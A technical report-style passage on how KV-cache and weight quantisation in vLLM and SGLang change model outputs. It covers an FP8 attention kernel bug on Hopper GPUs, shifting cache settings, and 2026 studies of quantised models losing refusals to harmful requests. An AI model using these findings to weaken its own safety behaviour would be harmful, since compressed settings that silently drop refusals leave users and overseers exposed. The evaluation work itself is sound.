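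The long-context results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct are stronger evidence of a loss. In a later study of caches, Kurtić and colleagues report MRCR scores of 45.8 per cent with a BF16 cache and 43.1 with FP8, a difference within the standard deviation of the repeats. But the FP8 cache scored lower in all four combinations of weights and GPU, which would happen only one time in sixteen if the cache format had no effect. The size of the loss is uncertain because the model's BF16 scores are erratic, with higher accuracy at 128,000 tokens than at 64,000.

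Kurtić and colleagues left prompts of 128,000 tokens out of the Llama result because the model's accuracy at that length was below 10 per cent even with a BF16 cache. With accuracy that low, the test could have shown little further loss from an FP8 cache.

None of these models broke down as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did in the perplexity test with vLLM's FP8 cache. The study didn't include that model, so the two findings are compatible, but they show that good results on a few models don't guarantee good results on others. The study also reports only average scores, not how many individual answers changed, and it doesn't test refusals, which need separate experiments.

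### An FP8 kernel that failed at 128,000 tokens

The Hopper results in the table come from a repaired kernel. Before the repair, the same setting could make a model nearly useless on long prompts.

The test that exposed the fault was a "needle in a haystack" task, in which a model must find one fact in a long text that also contains similar decoys. Kuebler (2025), in *Add two-level accumulation for SM90 FP8 FWD to mitigate long-context accuracy drops*, gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 128,000-token prompts. (Kuebler is the same engineer as Kübler, and SM90 is NVIDIA's code for Hopper.)

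| Cache and kernel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 91.2% |
| FP8, original kernel | 13.0% |
| FP8, repaired kernel | 89.2% |

The fault was in the last step of attention, the weighted average of the stored values v. Written as sums, the comparison of the query q with a key k and the average with weights aₜ are:

score for token t = Σ_d q_d × k_{t,d}

output = Σₜ aₜ × vₜ

The first sum runs over the head dimension, which is 128 in this model. The second runs over every token in the context, so it has 128,000 terms for a 128,000-token prompt.

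On a GPU, Tensor Cores multiply FP8 numbers and add the products to a running total in an accumulator. NVIDIA documents Hopper's FP8 accumulator as 32-bit, but in practice it keeps fewer bits. DeepSeek's engineers had encountered this limitation when training DeepSeek-V3. It has little effect on short sums, but in a long sum the running total can become so large that the accumulator drops much or all of each new term.

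For example, suppose an accumulator keeps three significant decimal digits and its total has reached 100. Adding 0.4 a thousand times should bring the total to 500, but it stays at 100 because the accumulator rounds each result of 100.4 back to 100.

Two-level accumulation avoids this by adding the terms in batches. In the example, the accumulator starts from zero and adds 100 terms, which gives exactly 40. The program adds the 40 to a second total that keeps more digits, then clears the accumulator for the next batch. After ten batches, the second total is 500. Kuebler's kernel does the same with tiles, the blocks of the matrix that the GPU processes one at a time, adding each tile's partial result to a true 32-bit register. The kernel doesn't use two-level accumulation to compare queries with keys because that sum is so short.

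The repair brought accuracy back to within two points of BF16. All three scores are multiples of 0.2 per cent, which suggests that the test had 500 questions. If so, the standard error of the difference could be as large as two points, depending on how many answers changed. The remaining gap may therefore be chance, but the earlier fall of 78 points is too large to be.

Blackwell's Tensor Cores don't have the problem, so vLLM uses its normal kernel there, from a library called FlashInfer, without the extra register.

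The failure therefore required all of an FP8 cache, a Hopper GPU, a build from before the repair, and a very long context. Kübler and colleagues report the drastic errors in sums of about 100,000 terms or more. A laboratory that checked the setting on school mathematics would probably have found nothing wrong and could then have used it for long documents. If an AI agent's transcript had reached that length, its evaluation score would have depended on the faulty kernel as much as on the model.

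### Why the release number may not identify the kernel

The maintainers merged the fix on 5 November 2025 into vLLM's own copy of Flash Attention, the library that contains the kernel. Users received it only when they installed a vLLM release that included the updated copy.

Kuebler also added a compile-time switch that turns the repair off and restores the old arithmetic, because the extra additions take time. With the repair on, generating text with an FP8 cache was about 5 per cent slower in three of the four attention layouts tested and 13 per cent slower on average in the fourth.

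Operators of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, have a stronger reason to use the switch. The model has a head dimension of 256, and the extra register takes up scarce space on the chip. The part of its prompt-processing time that grows with the square of the prompt length is about 1.6 times as large with FP8 as with BF16. Kübler and colleagues say disabling the repair could recover the speed, but they recommend extensive accuracy tests first. They also point to an unfinished alternative that adds to the 32-bit register only after every few tiles.

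Two servers can therefore report the same vLLM release, GPU and cache setting but still run different arithmetic.

### How the meaning of the cache setting changed

vLLM's users choose the cache format with an option called `kv_cache_dtype`. Its two most common values are `fp8` and `auto`, and both have changed meaning over time.

*FP8 E5M2 KV Cache*, an early guide to nm-vllm, Neural Magic's version of vLLM, used `fp8` to turn on a cache in the E5M2 format. A 2024 change to vLLM defined `fp8` as E4M3, with a scale factor of 1 unless the user supplied another.

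For a long time after that, the manual described a cache that only stored numbers in FP8. According to the older text, the setting saved memory but did not make vLLM faster, because vLLM had no kernel that combined the conversion with the attention calculation. According to the newer text, with Flash Attention 3 the same setting also makes vLLM convert the queries to FP8 and perform attention in FP8, so it rounds the calculation as well as the stored numbers.

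The manual was updated late. Kübler and colleagues list 0.10.2 as a release from before their repairs, when the FP8 attention kernel was already in use. The manual for release 0.14 still described only storage, and the new description appeared by release 0.17. For several releases, a user who followed the manual would have misunderstood what the engine computed on a Hopper GPU.

| Source | Meaning of `fp8` | Meaning of `auto` |
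|---|---|---|
| nm-vllm guide | E5M2 cache | Not covered |
| vLLM change, 2024 | E4M3 cache, scale 1 unless supplied | FP16 or BF16 |
| vLLM manual, release 0.14 | E4M3 storage only | The model's "unquantized" type |
| vLLM manual, by release 0.17 | E4M3 storage, plus FP8 attention with Flash Attention 3 | The model's default type |

The change in the last column means that `auto` can now produce an FP8 cache. The comment on this setting in vLLM's code names DeepSeek-V3.2 as a model that defaults to FP8. vLLM's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*, the instructions for the experimental version of that model, adds that the default is a custom FP8 format and that users must request BF16 explicitly. The exception was already in the code while the manual still described `auto` as unquantised.

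The model file can also determine the cache format. When the setting is `auto` and the file comes from ModelOpt, NVIDIA's quantisation tool, vLLM checks the file's configuration. It selects FP8 if the configuration specifies an 8-bit floating-point cache with fixed scales, and NVFP4 if it specifies a 4-bit floating-point cache. If the configuration specifies no cache format, a model with FP8 weights still uses its ordinary 16-bit cache.

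An earlier release of vLLM recognised only the 8-bit entry. If a file specified a 4-bit cache, vLLM printed a warning and used the ordinary default. The same file and setting could therefore run with a 16-bit cache before an upgrade and a 4-bit cache after it. An evaluator who leaves the option alone can identify the cache by reporting the value the engine selected at start-up, because "default cache precision" could mean either.

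### What calibration changes

With a scale factor of 1.0, E4M3 keeps its full precision for all numbers between about 0.016 and 448. If a model's keys and values lie in this range, calibration can improve accuracy only a little, because a floating-point format has about the same relative error throughout its normal range. This is a likely reason the uncalibrated caches in the study did well.

Calibration helps when some numbers fall outside the FP8 range. For example, if the software clips a key with a magnitude of 600 to 448, the error is 25 per cent. A calibrated scaling factor of 600 / 448 = 1.34 would preserve the key.

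Kübler and colleagues describe their uncalibrated results as a lower bound and expect calibrated scales to do better. This is reasonable but not certain, because a calibrated scale depends on the texts used to set it. If the largest key in those texts is 8, the factor is 8 / 448. If a real prompt later produces a key of 12, the software clips it to 8, whereas a factor of 1.0 would have stored 12 exactly. The example recipe in the vLLM manual calibrates on 512 chat conversations, each cut to 2,048 tokens. Such short texts may not contain the extreme values of a 128,000-token document, and this would need to be checked separately for each model.

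The study's clearest case for calibration is Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, which ran on Hopper-generation H200 GPUs with a different attention kernel, FlashMLA. With an uncalibrated FP8 cache, its MRCR score fell slightly at every prompt length. The error bands overlapped, so the drop at any single length could be chance, but chance alone would rarely lower the score at every length. With six lengths, for instance, the probability would be 1 in 64.

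Kübler and colleagues suggest calibration for Kimi-K2.5 but give no score for a calibrated cache, so how much calibration would recover is unknown. They also can't separate the effect of the model from that of the kernel, because the other models used different kernels.

They also advise operators to consider staying with BF16 if an uncalibrated FP8 cache brings accuracy below 95 per cent of the original. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct with BF16 weights misses that threshold on both types of GPU, recovering 94 and 93 per cent, although it meets the threshold on both with FP8 weights. The erratic baseline may account for the difference, but an operator can't tell from the cache setting alone whether a model will meet the threshold.

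### Leaving some layers in BF16

vLLM's option for exempting layers from cache quantisation accepts layer numbers or a type of layer, such as the sliding-window layers, which attend only to recent tokens.

The engine's developers give two different reasons for skipping these layers. In the study, the reason is speed, because a layer with a window of 128 tokens has so little to read that converting it to FP8 takes more time than it saves. vLLM's later manual describes sliding-window layers as more sensitive to cache quantisation, which is a claim about accuracy. The study's speed measurements on GPT-OSS 20B support the first reason, but Kübler and colleagues published no accuracy scores for that model.

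The best choice of layers to quantise also varies between models. The recommended setup skips the sliding-window layers in GPT-OSS 20B but quantises them in Gemma 4 E2B, whose windows are four times as long. "FP8 cache" may therefore cover all of one model's attention layers but only some of another's.

A new vLLM release can change whether an FP8 cache speeds up generation. On an H100 GPU, vLLM 0.10.2 generated text from GPT-OSS 20B faster with an FP8 cache only for contexts above about 740,000 tokens, far beyond ordinary use. In release 0.19.1, with FP8 skipped for the sliding-window layers, the threshold was about 7,700 tokens. An operator who upgrades vLLM has a new reason to turn on the FP8 cache, and the model's outputs may then change because of both the new version and the cache setting.

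### Caches with three or four bits

In May 2026, Kurtić and colleagues compared BF16 and FP8 caches with four versions of TurboQuant, the storage-only scheme, on the same kinds of tests. The table shows the MRCR scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct and the reasoning results of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. It also includes the perplexity increases listed in vLLM's code documentation.

| Cache | Bits per key, value | MRCR score | Reasoning compared with BF16 | Perplexity increase |
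|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16, 16 | 45.8% | – | – |
| FP8 | 8, 8 | 43.1% | over 98% recovered | not listed |
| TurboQuant | 8, 4 | 43.0% | over 98% recovered | 1.2% |
| TurboQuant | 4, 4 | 42.3% | 96% recovered | 2.7% |
| TurboQuant | 3, 4 | 33.5% | losses of up to about 20 points | 10.6% |
| TurboQuant | 3, 3 | 31.2% | losses of up to about 20 points | 20.6% |

The MRCR score dropped sharply, by 8.8 points, when the keys went from four bits to three and the values stayed at four. Reducing the values to three bits as well lowered the score by only another 2.3 points.

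The attention formula may explain this. An error in a key changes the token's comparison score, which the softmax exponentiates, so a score error of 0.5 multiplies the token's weight by about 1.65 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. An error in a value enters the weighted sum directly, and errors from different tokens can partly cancel there.

With 3-bit keys, this model's losses were concentrated at longer contexts, between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the researchers scored only up to 64,000 tokens, lost much less. Its MRCR score was about 52 per cent with 4-bit keys and values, 48.6 with 3-bit keys and 4-bit values, and 50.3 with 3-bit keys and values. The last setting uses fewer bits than the second but scored higher, so differences of about two points on this test are probably noise.

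The losses also depended on the task and the size of the model. The 3-bit caches lowered the Qwen model's score by only about 4 points on the easier MATH-500 problems, compared with about 20 points on harder mathematics and programming. A check on an easy benchmark could therefore miss most of the loss. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with more than 200 billion parameters, lost up to about 8 points on the same hard tests.

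The evidence on hardware FP4 formats conflicts. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Inference for Long Context and Large Batch Sizes* reports that an NVFP4 cache lost less than 1 per cent of accuracy on four benchmarks, including a retrieval test with 64,000-token prompts. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B scored 5 per cent higher with an NVFP4 cache than with an MXFP4 one. Yet NVFP4 caches did badly in two of the token-by-token comparisons described earlier. The models, kernels and scale factors differed, so none of these results can be generalised to all NVFP4 caches.

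The names of the 4-bit formats are easy to confuse. vLLM has an `nvfp4` setting and an `nvfp4_4over6` setting, which uses the same layout but sets its scale factors by the Four Over Six method. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running models cheaply, compares `nvfp4` with two other 4-bit options in vLLM, one from TurboQuant and one that stores integers. SGLang's manual lists an experimental cache format called `fp4_mx_block16`, which resembles MXFP4 but uses blocks of 16 values instead of the standard 32.

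Servers can also differ in how they compute attention from the stored cache. NVIDIA's implementation first converts an NVFP4 cache to FP8. When SGLang processes a prompt on a Blackwell GPU, it can either make the same conversion or use the 4-bit numbers directly. Two SGLang servers with the same GPU and the same stored cache can therefore produce different logits.

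## Experiments on refusals and other safety behaviour

A quantised model could keep its accuracy and still refuse fewer harmful requests, so safety behaviour needs its own experiments. Two studies from 2026 tested refusals in models running with a compressed cache, and their main results seem to conflict.

### Two studies of a compressed cache

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Most of the prompts are harmful requests, but some are harmless requests that look harmful, and others test whether a model follows instructions. They kept the weights at 16 bits. For the main results, they rounded the cached keys and values to integers of 2 to 8 bits and converted them straight back. The models used greedy decoding, and the WildGuard classifier labelled each response as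 a refusal or compliance.

The main measure is the conditional flip rate:

conditional flip rate = (16-bit refusals that become compliance) / (all 16-bit refusals)

On AdvBench, a set of 520 direct harmful requests, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, although its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B began to lose refusals at 6 bits and had lost 90.3 per cent of them at 4 bits, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B kept nearly all of theirs until the cache was reduced to 2 bits.

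The researchers also tested a real FP8 cache on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using vLLM 0.13.0 on an RTX 3090 GPU and 100 AdvBench prompts. The model refused 99 prompts with a 16-bit cache, 93 with E4M3 and 69 with E5M2. The conditional flip rates were 7.1 per cent for E4M3 and 30.3 per cent for E5M2.

In the single-author technical report *KV-Cache Quantization x Safety*, Kadadekar (2026) found that storing the KV cache in FP8 (E4M3) had no significant effect on safety. The report tested two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen2.5-1.5B in vLLM 0.19.1 on a laptop's RTX 4080 GPU, with 16-bit weights and a temperature of zero. Many of the 24,054 responses repeat the same prompts at other context lengths and batch sizes. The main safety comparison uses 518 prompts per model, with 270 for refusals, 198 for social bias and 50 for truthfulness.

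| Model | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18 | 14 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45 | 35 | 0.31 |

### Refusals lost and refusals gained

The conditional flip rate does not count changes from compliance to refusal. It can never be negative, so any disturbance that turns some refusals into compliance looks like a loss of safety, even if just as many answers change the other way. Xu and colleagues also published overall refusal rates, from which we can calculate the missing changes. The table gives these changes for the 520 AdvBench prompts.

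| Model and cache | Refusals at 16 bits | Lost | Gained | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 328 | 50 | 44 | 322 |
| Mistral-7B, 3 bits | 328 | 56 | 58 | 330 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 bits | 378 | 40 | 40 | 378 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 515 | 465 | 2 | 52 |

Mistral-7B's refusal rate barely changed with a 4-bit cache, falling from 63.1 to 61.9 per cent. Fifty refusals became compliant answers and 44 compliant answers became refusals, a difference that chance alone would often produce. Those 44 were 23 per cent of the model's compliant answers, so someone who counted only them might conclude that compression had made the model safer. At 3 bits, the model lost 17 per cent of its refusals but refused slightly more often overall. The Mistral result is good evidence that individual answers change, but little evidence that the refusal rate falls.

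Qwen2.5-7B's refusals did collapse, but anyone who checked the model's general quality would have noticed a problem. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, and the share of instruction-following prompts it passed fell from 69.5 to 16.6 per cent. WildGuard also labelled 97 per cent of its answers to harmless prompts as refusals, up from 5 per cent.

Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a loss of refusals that perplexity would not show. A 4-bit cache raised its perplexity by 3 per cent, but the model lost 26 refusals on AdvBench and gained at most 8.

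In a control experiment for *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) converted three small models to 8-bit weights, which left the probabilities they gave to a reference text almost unchanged. Between 3.0 and 10.1 per cent of the safety labels changed, depending on the model, but no model's rate of harmful output moved by more than 1.2 percentage points, and none of these shifts was significant.

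Some flips may not come from quantisation. When Xu and colleagues re-ran Qwen2.5-7B with a 16-bit cache in a new software container, its instruction-following pass rate fell from 69.5 to 64.0 per cent. They attribute the difference to small numerical variations between software environments.

### "No significant effect" and "shown equivalent"

A p-value above 0.05 means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. To show that two configurations are equivalent, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance and then show that the data rule out any larger difference. Kadadekar chose a margin of 3 percentage points.

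| Model | Change in safety score | 95% confidence interval | Significant? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | −2.5 to +1.8 | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | −2.7 to +1.4 | No | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.3 | No | No |

Qwen's interval includes zero, so the change is not significant. But it also includes a loss of six points, which would matter in most safety evaluations. (The Qwen figures do not fully agree with each other. A split of 45 to 35 in 518 prompts is a net loss of 1.9 points, and partial credit on the truthfulness questions can explain only part of the gap.)

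Of the 22 comparisons in the report, including those at other context lengths and batch sizes, 9 passed the equivalence test. A claim of equivalence means little without its margin, since 17 would have passed with a margin of 5 points and only 2 with a margin of 1 point.

Each comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 3.4 to 8.4 points, depending on the comparison, and Kadadekar argues from this that the null results are not due to small samples. But all of these effects are larger than the 3-point margin, so the study could easily have missed an effect that is important by its own standard.

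### Why the results seem to conflict

The overall safety score combines five tasks, which hides a clear pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 100 AdvBench prompts, the FP8 cache reduced its refusals from 98 to 92. On 50 prompts derived from JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, they fell from 37 to 30. All 13 changes on these two sets went from refusal to compliance. If both directions were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 4,000 tries. That figure exaggerates the evidence because these two sets were singled out after seeing the results, but chance is still a poor explanation.

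The two studies therefore nearly agree where they overlap. With an E4M3 cache, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 6 of its 98 AdvBench refusals in one study, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 7 of 99 in the other. The 7B model also gained one refusal. A seven-to-one split has a p-value of 0.07, so that result would not have passed Kadadekar's significance test either.

Much of the remaining conflict between results comes from the choice of models. The Llama 3.2 models showed no consistent change on AdvBench, as one refused four more prompts under FP8 and the other refused three fewer. Qwen2.5 had problems beyond refusals. The 1.5B model's score on general-knowledge and science questions fell by a significant 6.8 points, and the 7B model broke down with vLLM's FP8 cache in the perplexity test described earlier. The weakness does not extend to the whole family, since Qwen2.5-72B lost only 0.2 per cent of its AdvBench refusals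 even with a 4-bit integer cache.

The number format also matters. The largest losses in the eleven-model study came from caches of 6 bits or fewer, while Kadadekar tested only 8-bit E4M3. With 8-bit integers, no model's refusal rate on AdvBench changed by more than 0.6 points, which fits the null result for the Llama models.

FP8 can be worse than 8-bit integers for a model with very large keys. Between 64 and 128, E4M3 has steps of 8 and rounding errors of up to 4, while E5M2 has steps of 16 and errors of up to 8. An 8-bit integer grid that covers −128 to 128 has steps of about 1 and errors of up to about 0.5. FP8 is more precise for small numbers, but a few large keys can dominate the attention scores. This may be why Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.2 per cent of its refusals with simulated 8-bit integers, 7.1 per cent with E4M3 and 30.3 per cent with E5M2. The old nm-vllm guide used `fp8` to mean E5M2,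 so a command copied from it could have affected refusals much more than the same setting in a current release.

Badly chosen scale factors are a less likely cause. Xu and colleagues do not state the scale factors used in their vLLM test, and Kadadekar's list of server settings includes no calibration. In a separate test on an AMD GPU, however, Qwen2.5-7B lost 3 of 19 refusals with FP8 storage and a calculated scale for every channel, compared with 1 of 19 with 8-bit integers. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a model can lose refusals even with suitable scales.

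Context length does not explain the difference either. Xu and colleagues put up to 8,192 tokens of encyclopaedic text before the harmful requests, with a 4-bit cache, and Kadadekar used up to 2,048 tokens of padding with an FP8 cache. Neither found losses that grew steadily with length. These contexts are far shorter than the roughly 100,000 tokens at which vLLM's old FP8 kernel failed, and neither vLLM test used a Hopper GPU, so the tests did not cover that fault.

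### A geometric account of lost refusals

Xu and colleagues explain the differences between models by where each one represents refusal. Earlier research had found that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activations. Perplexity, by contrast, depends on all of them. If rounding adds similar noise everywhere, a direction with a weak signal suffers most:

SNR of the refusal directions = α × SNR of the full activations

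SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and α is the average energy per dimension in the refusal directions divided by the average over all dimensions. An α between 0.001 and 0.01 would make refusals 100 to 1,000 times as sensitive to noise. That would be enough to explain how refusals could fail while perplexity stays steady.

The second part of the account concerns channels, which are the individual numbers in each key or value vector. As in an FP4 block, an outlier makes the grid coarser for every value that shares its scale factor. Suppose an outlier channel has a range of 100 and a channel that carries the refusal signal has a range of 5. A 4-bit grid divides the range of 100 into 15 steps of 6.7 each, so rounding leaves the refusal channel with only one or two possible values. With its own scale factor, the refusal channel would have steps of 0.33.

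If the refusal signal is in the outlier channel itself, a separate scale factor helps much less. The researchers therefore measured how much of the damage separate factors remove:

per-channel reduction = 1 − (flip rate with one factor per channel) / (flip rate with one shared factor)

At each model's most sensitive layer, the reduction was 100 per cent for Gemma 2 9B and 54.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. According to the theory, models whose refusal signal lies in the outliers should show a low reduction, which the researchers define as under 30 per cent. None of the eleven models showed a reduction below 50 per cent, so the study contains no clear example of such a model.

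Repairs based on this explanation often worked. Keeping the first two layers of Qwen2.5-7B's cache in 16 bits reduced the model's loss at 4 bits from 90.3 to 1.9 per cent. Gemma 2 9B's loss at 2 bits fell from 92.0 to 2.7 per cent when each group of 64 channels had its own scale factor. In eight of nine models, rounding only the keys caused at least three quarters of the damage. This agrees with the TurboQuant results, where accuracy depended more on the precision of the keys than on that of the values.

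The repairs show where the damage is, but not that it is specific to refusals. Qwen2.5-7B could barely predict text with a 4-bit cache, so protecting its first layers probably restored much more than its refusals. The predictions can also be wrong for individual models. In one test, finer scale factors increased Llama 3.1 8B's losses by 46 per cent.

### How the grader affects the result

A model can decline a request without using a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, call such a response a soft refusal. They gave 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, each after about 2,000 tokens of neutral text, and had several graders label the same responses. Their compression method deletes 70 per cent of the cached tokens and doesn't round the rest, so the experiment is evidence about graders but not about FP8.

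| Grader | Refusals, full cache | Refusals, compressed cache |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B as judge | 95.0% | 95.5% |

A human annotator read the 56 responses on which the keyword search and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53, so most of the apparent loss of safety was a change in how refusals were worded. The two measures differed even more for a Llama-3.2-3B model with 4-bit weights, where the keyword refusal rate fell from 96 to 39 per cent while the classifier's rate stayed at 100. On a different set of 200 prompts, however, both rates fell by 4.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B, so a drop in keyword refusals can also mean that the model refuses less often.

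Kadadekar's main results come from matching text patterns, which can miss soft refusals. A second grader, the language model Gemma 3 12B, gave the same labels as the pattern matching on 90 per cent of AdvBench responses but on only 75 per cent of all safety responses. Some of the 13 refusals that Qwen2.5-1.5B lost may therefore have been soft refusals. However, informal checks with Gemma's labels gave slightly larger changes overall. Xu and colleagues used a classifier that matched human labels on 94 per cent of 200 sampled responses, so soft refusals are unlikely to explain their results.

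Model-based graders also disagree about the size of an effect. Kaya measured how much more often Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful output with 4-bit weights under one stress test. The increase was 6.2 points according to a language-model judge, 11.0 according to the classifier Llama Guard 3, and 19.4 according to human labels, with a 95 per cent interval of 6 to 33 for the human-label figure. Many responses reached the 128-token limit. The judge tended to count only responses that already contained harmful content, while the human annotator also counted those that had clearly started to provide it.

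A grader needs a category for broken output. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports that one version of Gemma-7B, quantised with SmoothQuant, gave invalid answers to 99.8 per cent of harmful prompts. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 6.9 per cent to zero, so a table that listed only unsafe answers would have shown this model as the safest.

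### Quantised weights

FP8 weights had little effect on refusals in the available tests. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the share of safe answers fell from 92.9 to 92.4 per cent for Gemma-7B and from 83.3 to 82.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Both changes were smaller than the standard deviations, which ranged from 1.5 to 3.8 points.

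Beam's developers tested FP8 weights with an FP8 cache, and NVFP4 weights with a BF16 cache. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests in BF16, 89.7 per cent in FP8 and 88.5 per cent in NVFP4. It complied with between 81.5 and 82.1 per cent of harmless requests in all three formats. These totals are reassuring for this model but, like benchmark averages, they could hide changes in individual answers.

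Quantising weights to 4 bits has increased refusals in some cases and reduced them in others. In the stress test where 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful, Kaya found no change in Llama-3.2-3B. In a second stress test, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of harmful requests at full precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits, while Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change. The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

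The format and the software affected the results as much as the number of bits did. MXFP4 weights barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's harmful output in the first test but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 16.0 points in the second. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format from llama.cpp, did not shift either model's results.

Kaya then tested whether the shifts came from the size of the rounding error or from its pattern. Random errors of the same size moved the rates by a few points in either direction, and these shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the shift. Adding half the real error lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.8 points, a little over half the full effect. The direction of the shift depends on exactly how each weight was rounded, so two 4-bit files of the same model can behave differently.

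*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), a separate study of 51 combinations of model and weight format, found much larger losses. In nine of them, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while a score for text quality held steady or rose. Seven of the nine used 4-bit weights made with AWQ or GPTQ, and the largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B. Q4_K_M again did well, changing refusals by at most 2.7 points across six models. A second grader, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses and confirmed all nine cases.

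These results complicate the geometric account. Kadadekar compared the refusal direction before and after quantisation in the AWQ and GPTQ models. The cosine similarity (1 means identical directions) was above 0.97 in every model, including those that had lost most of their refusals, so a model can evidently keep the direction and still stop refusing. Kaya found that rounding errors pushed activations along the refusal direction in some versions whose behaviour had not changed. Both findings concern weights, so they don't refute the explanation for caches, but they show that measuring the direction can't replace counting refusals.

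Accuracy is also a poor substitute for measuring refusals directly. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested several models on medical questions and on harmful medical requests. With 4-bit weights, Qwen2.5-7B kept its exam accuracy better than any other model but had the largest fall in refusal rate, at 17.8 per cent.

### Honesty, bias and other conduct

The cache study by Kadadekar includes small tests of truthfulness and bias. On 50 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the FP8 cache changed the three models' scores by +2, −4 and 0 points. Each question is worth two points, so no score changed by more than two questions. On 198 questions about social groups, the changes ranged from −1.0 to +1.5 points. The two graders agreed on only about 70 per cent of the answers in both tests, so grading errors could hide small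 effects.

Quantisation may impair instruction following more than refusal. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B with an 8-bit integer cache refused as many AdvBench requests as before, but its pass rate on instruction following fell from 69.5 to 59.9 per cent. Their two 16-bit runs differed by 5.5 points, which could account for part of this fall.

Neither cache study measured sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) or how models behave as agents. The results for refusals may not carry over to either. Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its response, whereas an agent makes many decisions over thousands of tokens.

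### Greedy decoding and sampled refusal rates

Both cache studies used greedy decoding for their main results, so each prompt counts as either a refusal or compliance. As with accuracy, this can hide changes that appear at a positive temperature. Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses, and quantisation lowers the probability of refusal from 0.95 to 0.70. The greedy answer is still a refusal, but sampled compliance rises from 5 to 30 per cent. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the greedy answer changes to compliance, although sampled compliance rises by only two percentage points.

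Xu and colleagues repeated part of their work at a temperature of 0.6, using integer caches, four models and three random seeds. The conditional flip rates stayed within 5 percentage points of those under greedy decoding, and Mistral-7B's averaged 15.6 per cent. But these figures again count only lost refusals, and the researchers give no matching count for two sampled runs with a 16-bit cache. That control could matter a great deal, because *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) reports that two runs of an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.7 disagreed on the outcome of 9 out of 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. Refusals may vary less between runs, but neither cache study measured how an FP8 cache changes the refusal rate at a positive temperature.

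## Experiments that change only the inference server

Two servers can compute different logits from the same 16-bit weights and prompt. The hardware rounds the result of every floating-point addition, so a sum depends on the order in which the program adds its terms.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can store only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078).

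| Order | First addition | Second addition | Result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers first | 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043 | 1.0043, rounds up | 1.0078 |
| 1.0 added earlier | 0.0016 + 1.0 = 1.0016, rounds to 1 | 1.0027, rounds down | 1 |

FP32 gives the same result in both orders here because its steps near 1 are 65,536 times finer. Even in FP32, though, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order, but only in the last bit. Thinking Machines added eight numbers that should sum to zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

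A matrix multiplication in a language model adds up thousands of products for each output number, and the kernel divides this work among the GPU's cores. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. Doing the same with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. Spreading a layer over several GPUs divides the sums further. A new build of the server may also contain a different kernel, or the same kernel with different block sizes. The batch size, the number of GPUs and the build therefore all affect the order of addition.

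### Batch invariance

Some GPU kernels add numbers in whatever order the cores finish, which can vary between runs. This is a common explanation for varying outputs, but a language model normally uses none of these kernels to generate text. When Thinking Machines repeated one BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

The main cause is the number of requests that the server processes together. A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on how many others share the batch, and most fast kernels are not. Thinking Machines multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch with 2,047 other rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, although the example exaggerates the problem because its products reach a million and mostly cancel. A server can therefore be deterministic for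 a given set of simultaneous requests and still seem random to each user, who has no control over the other traffic.

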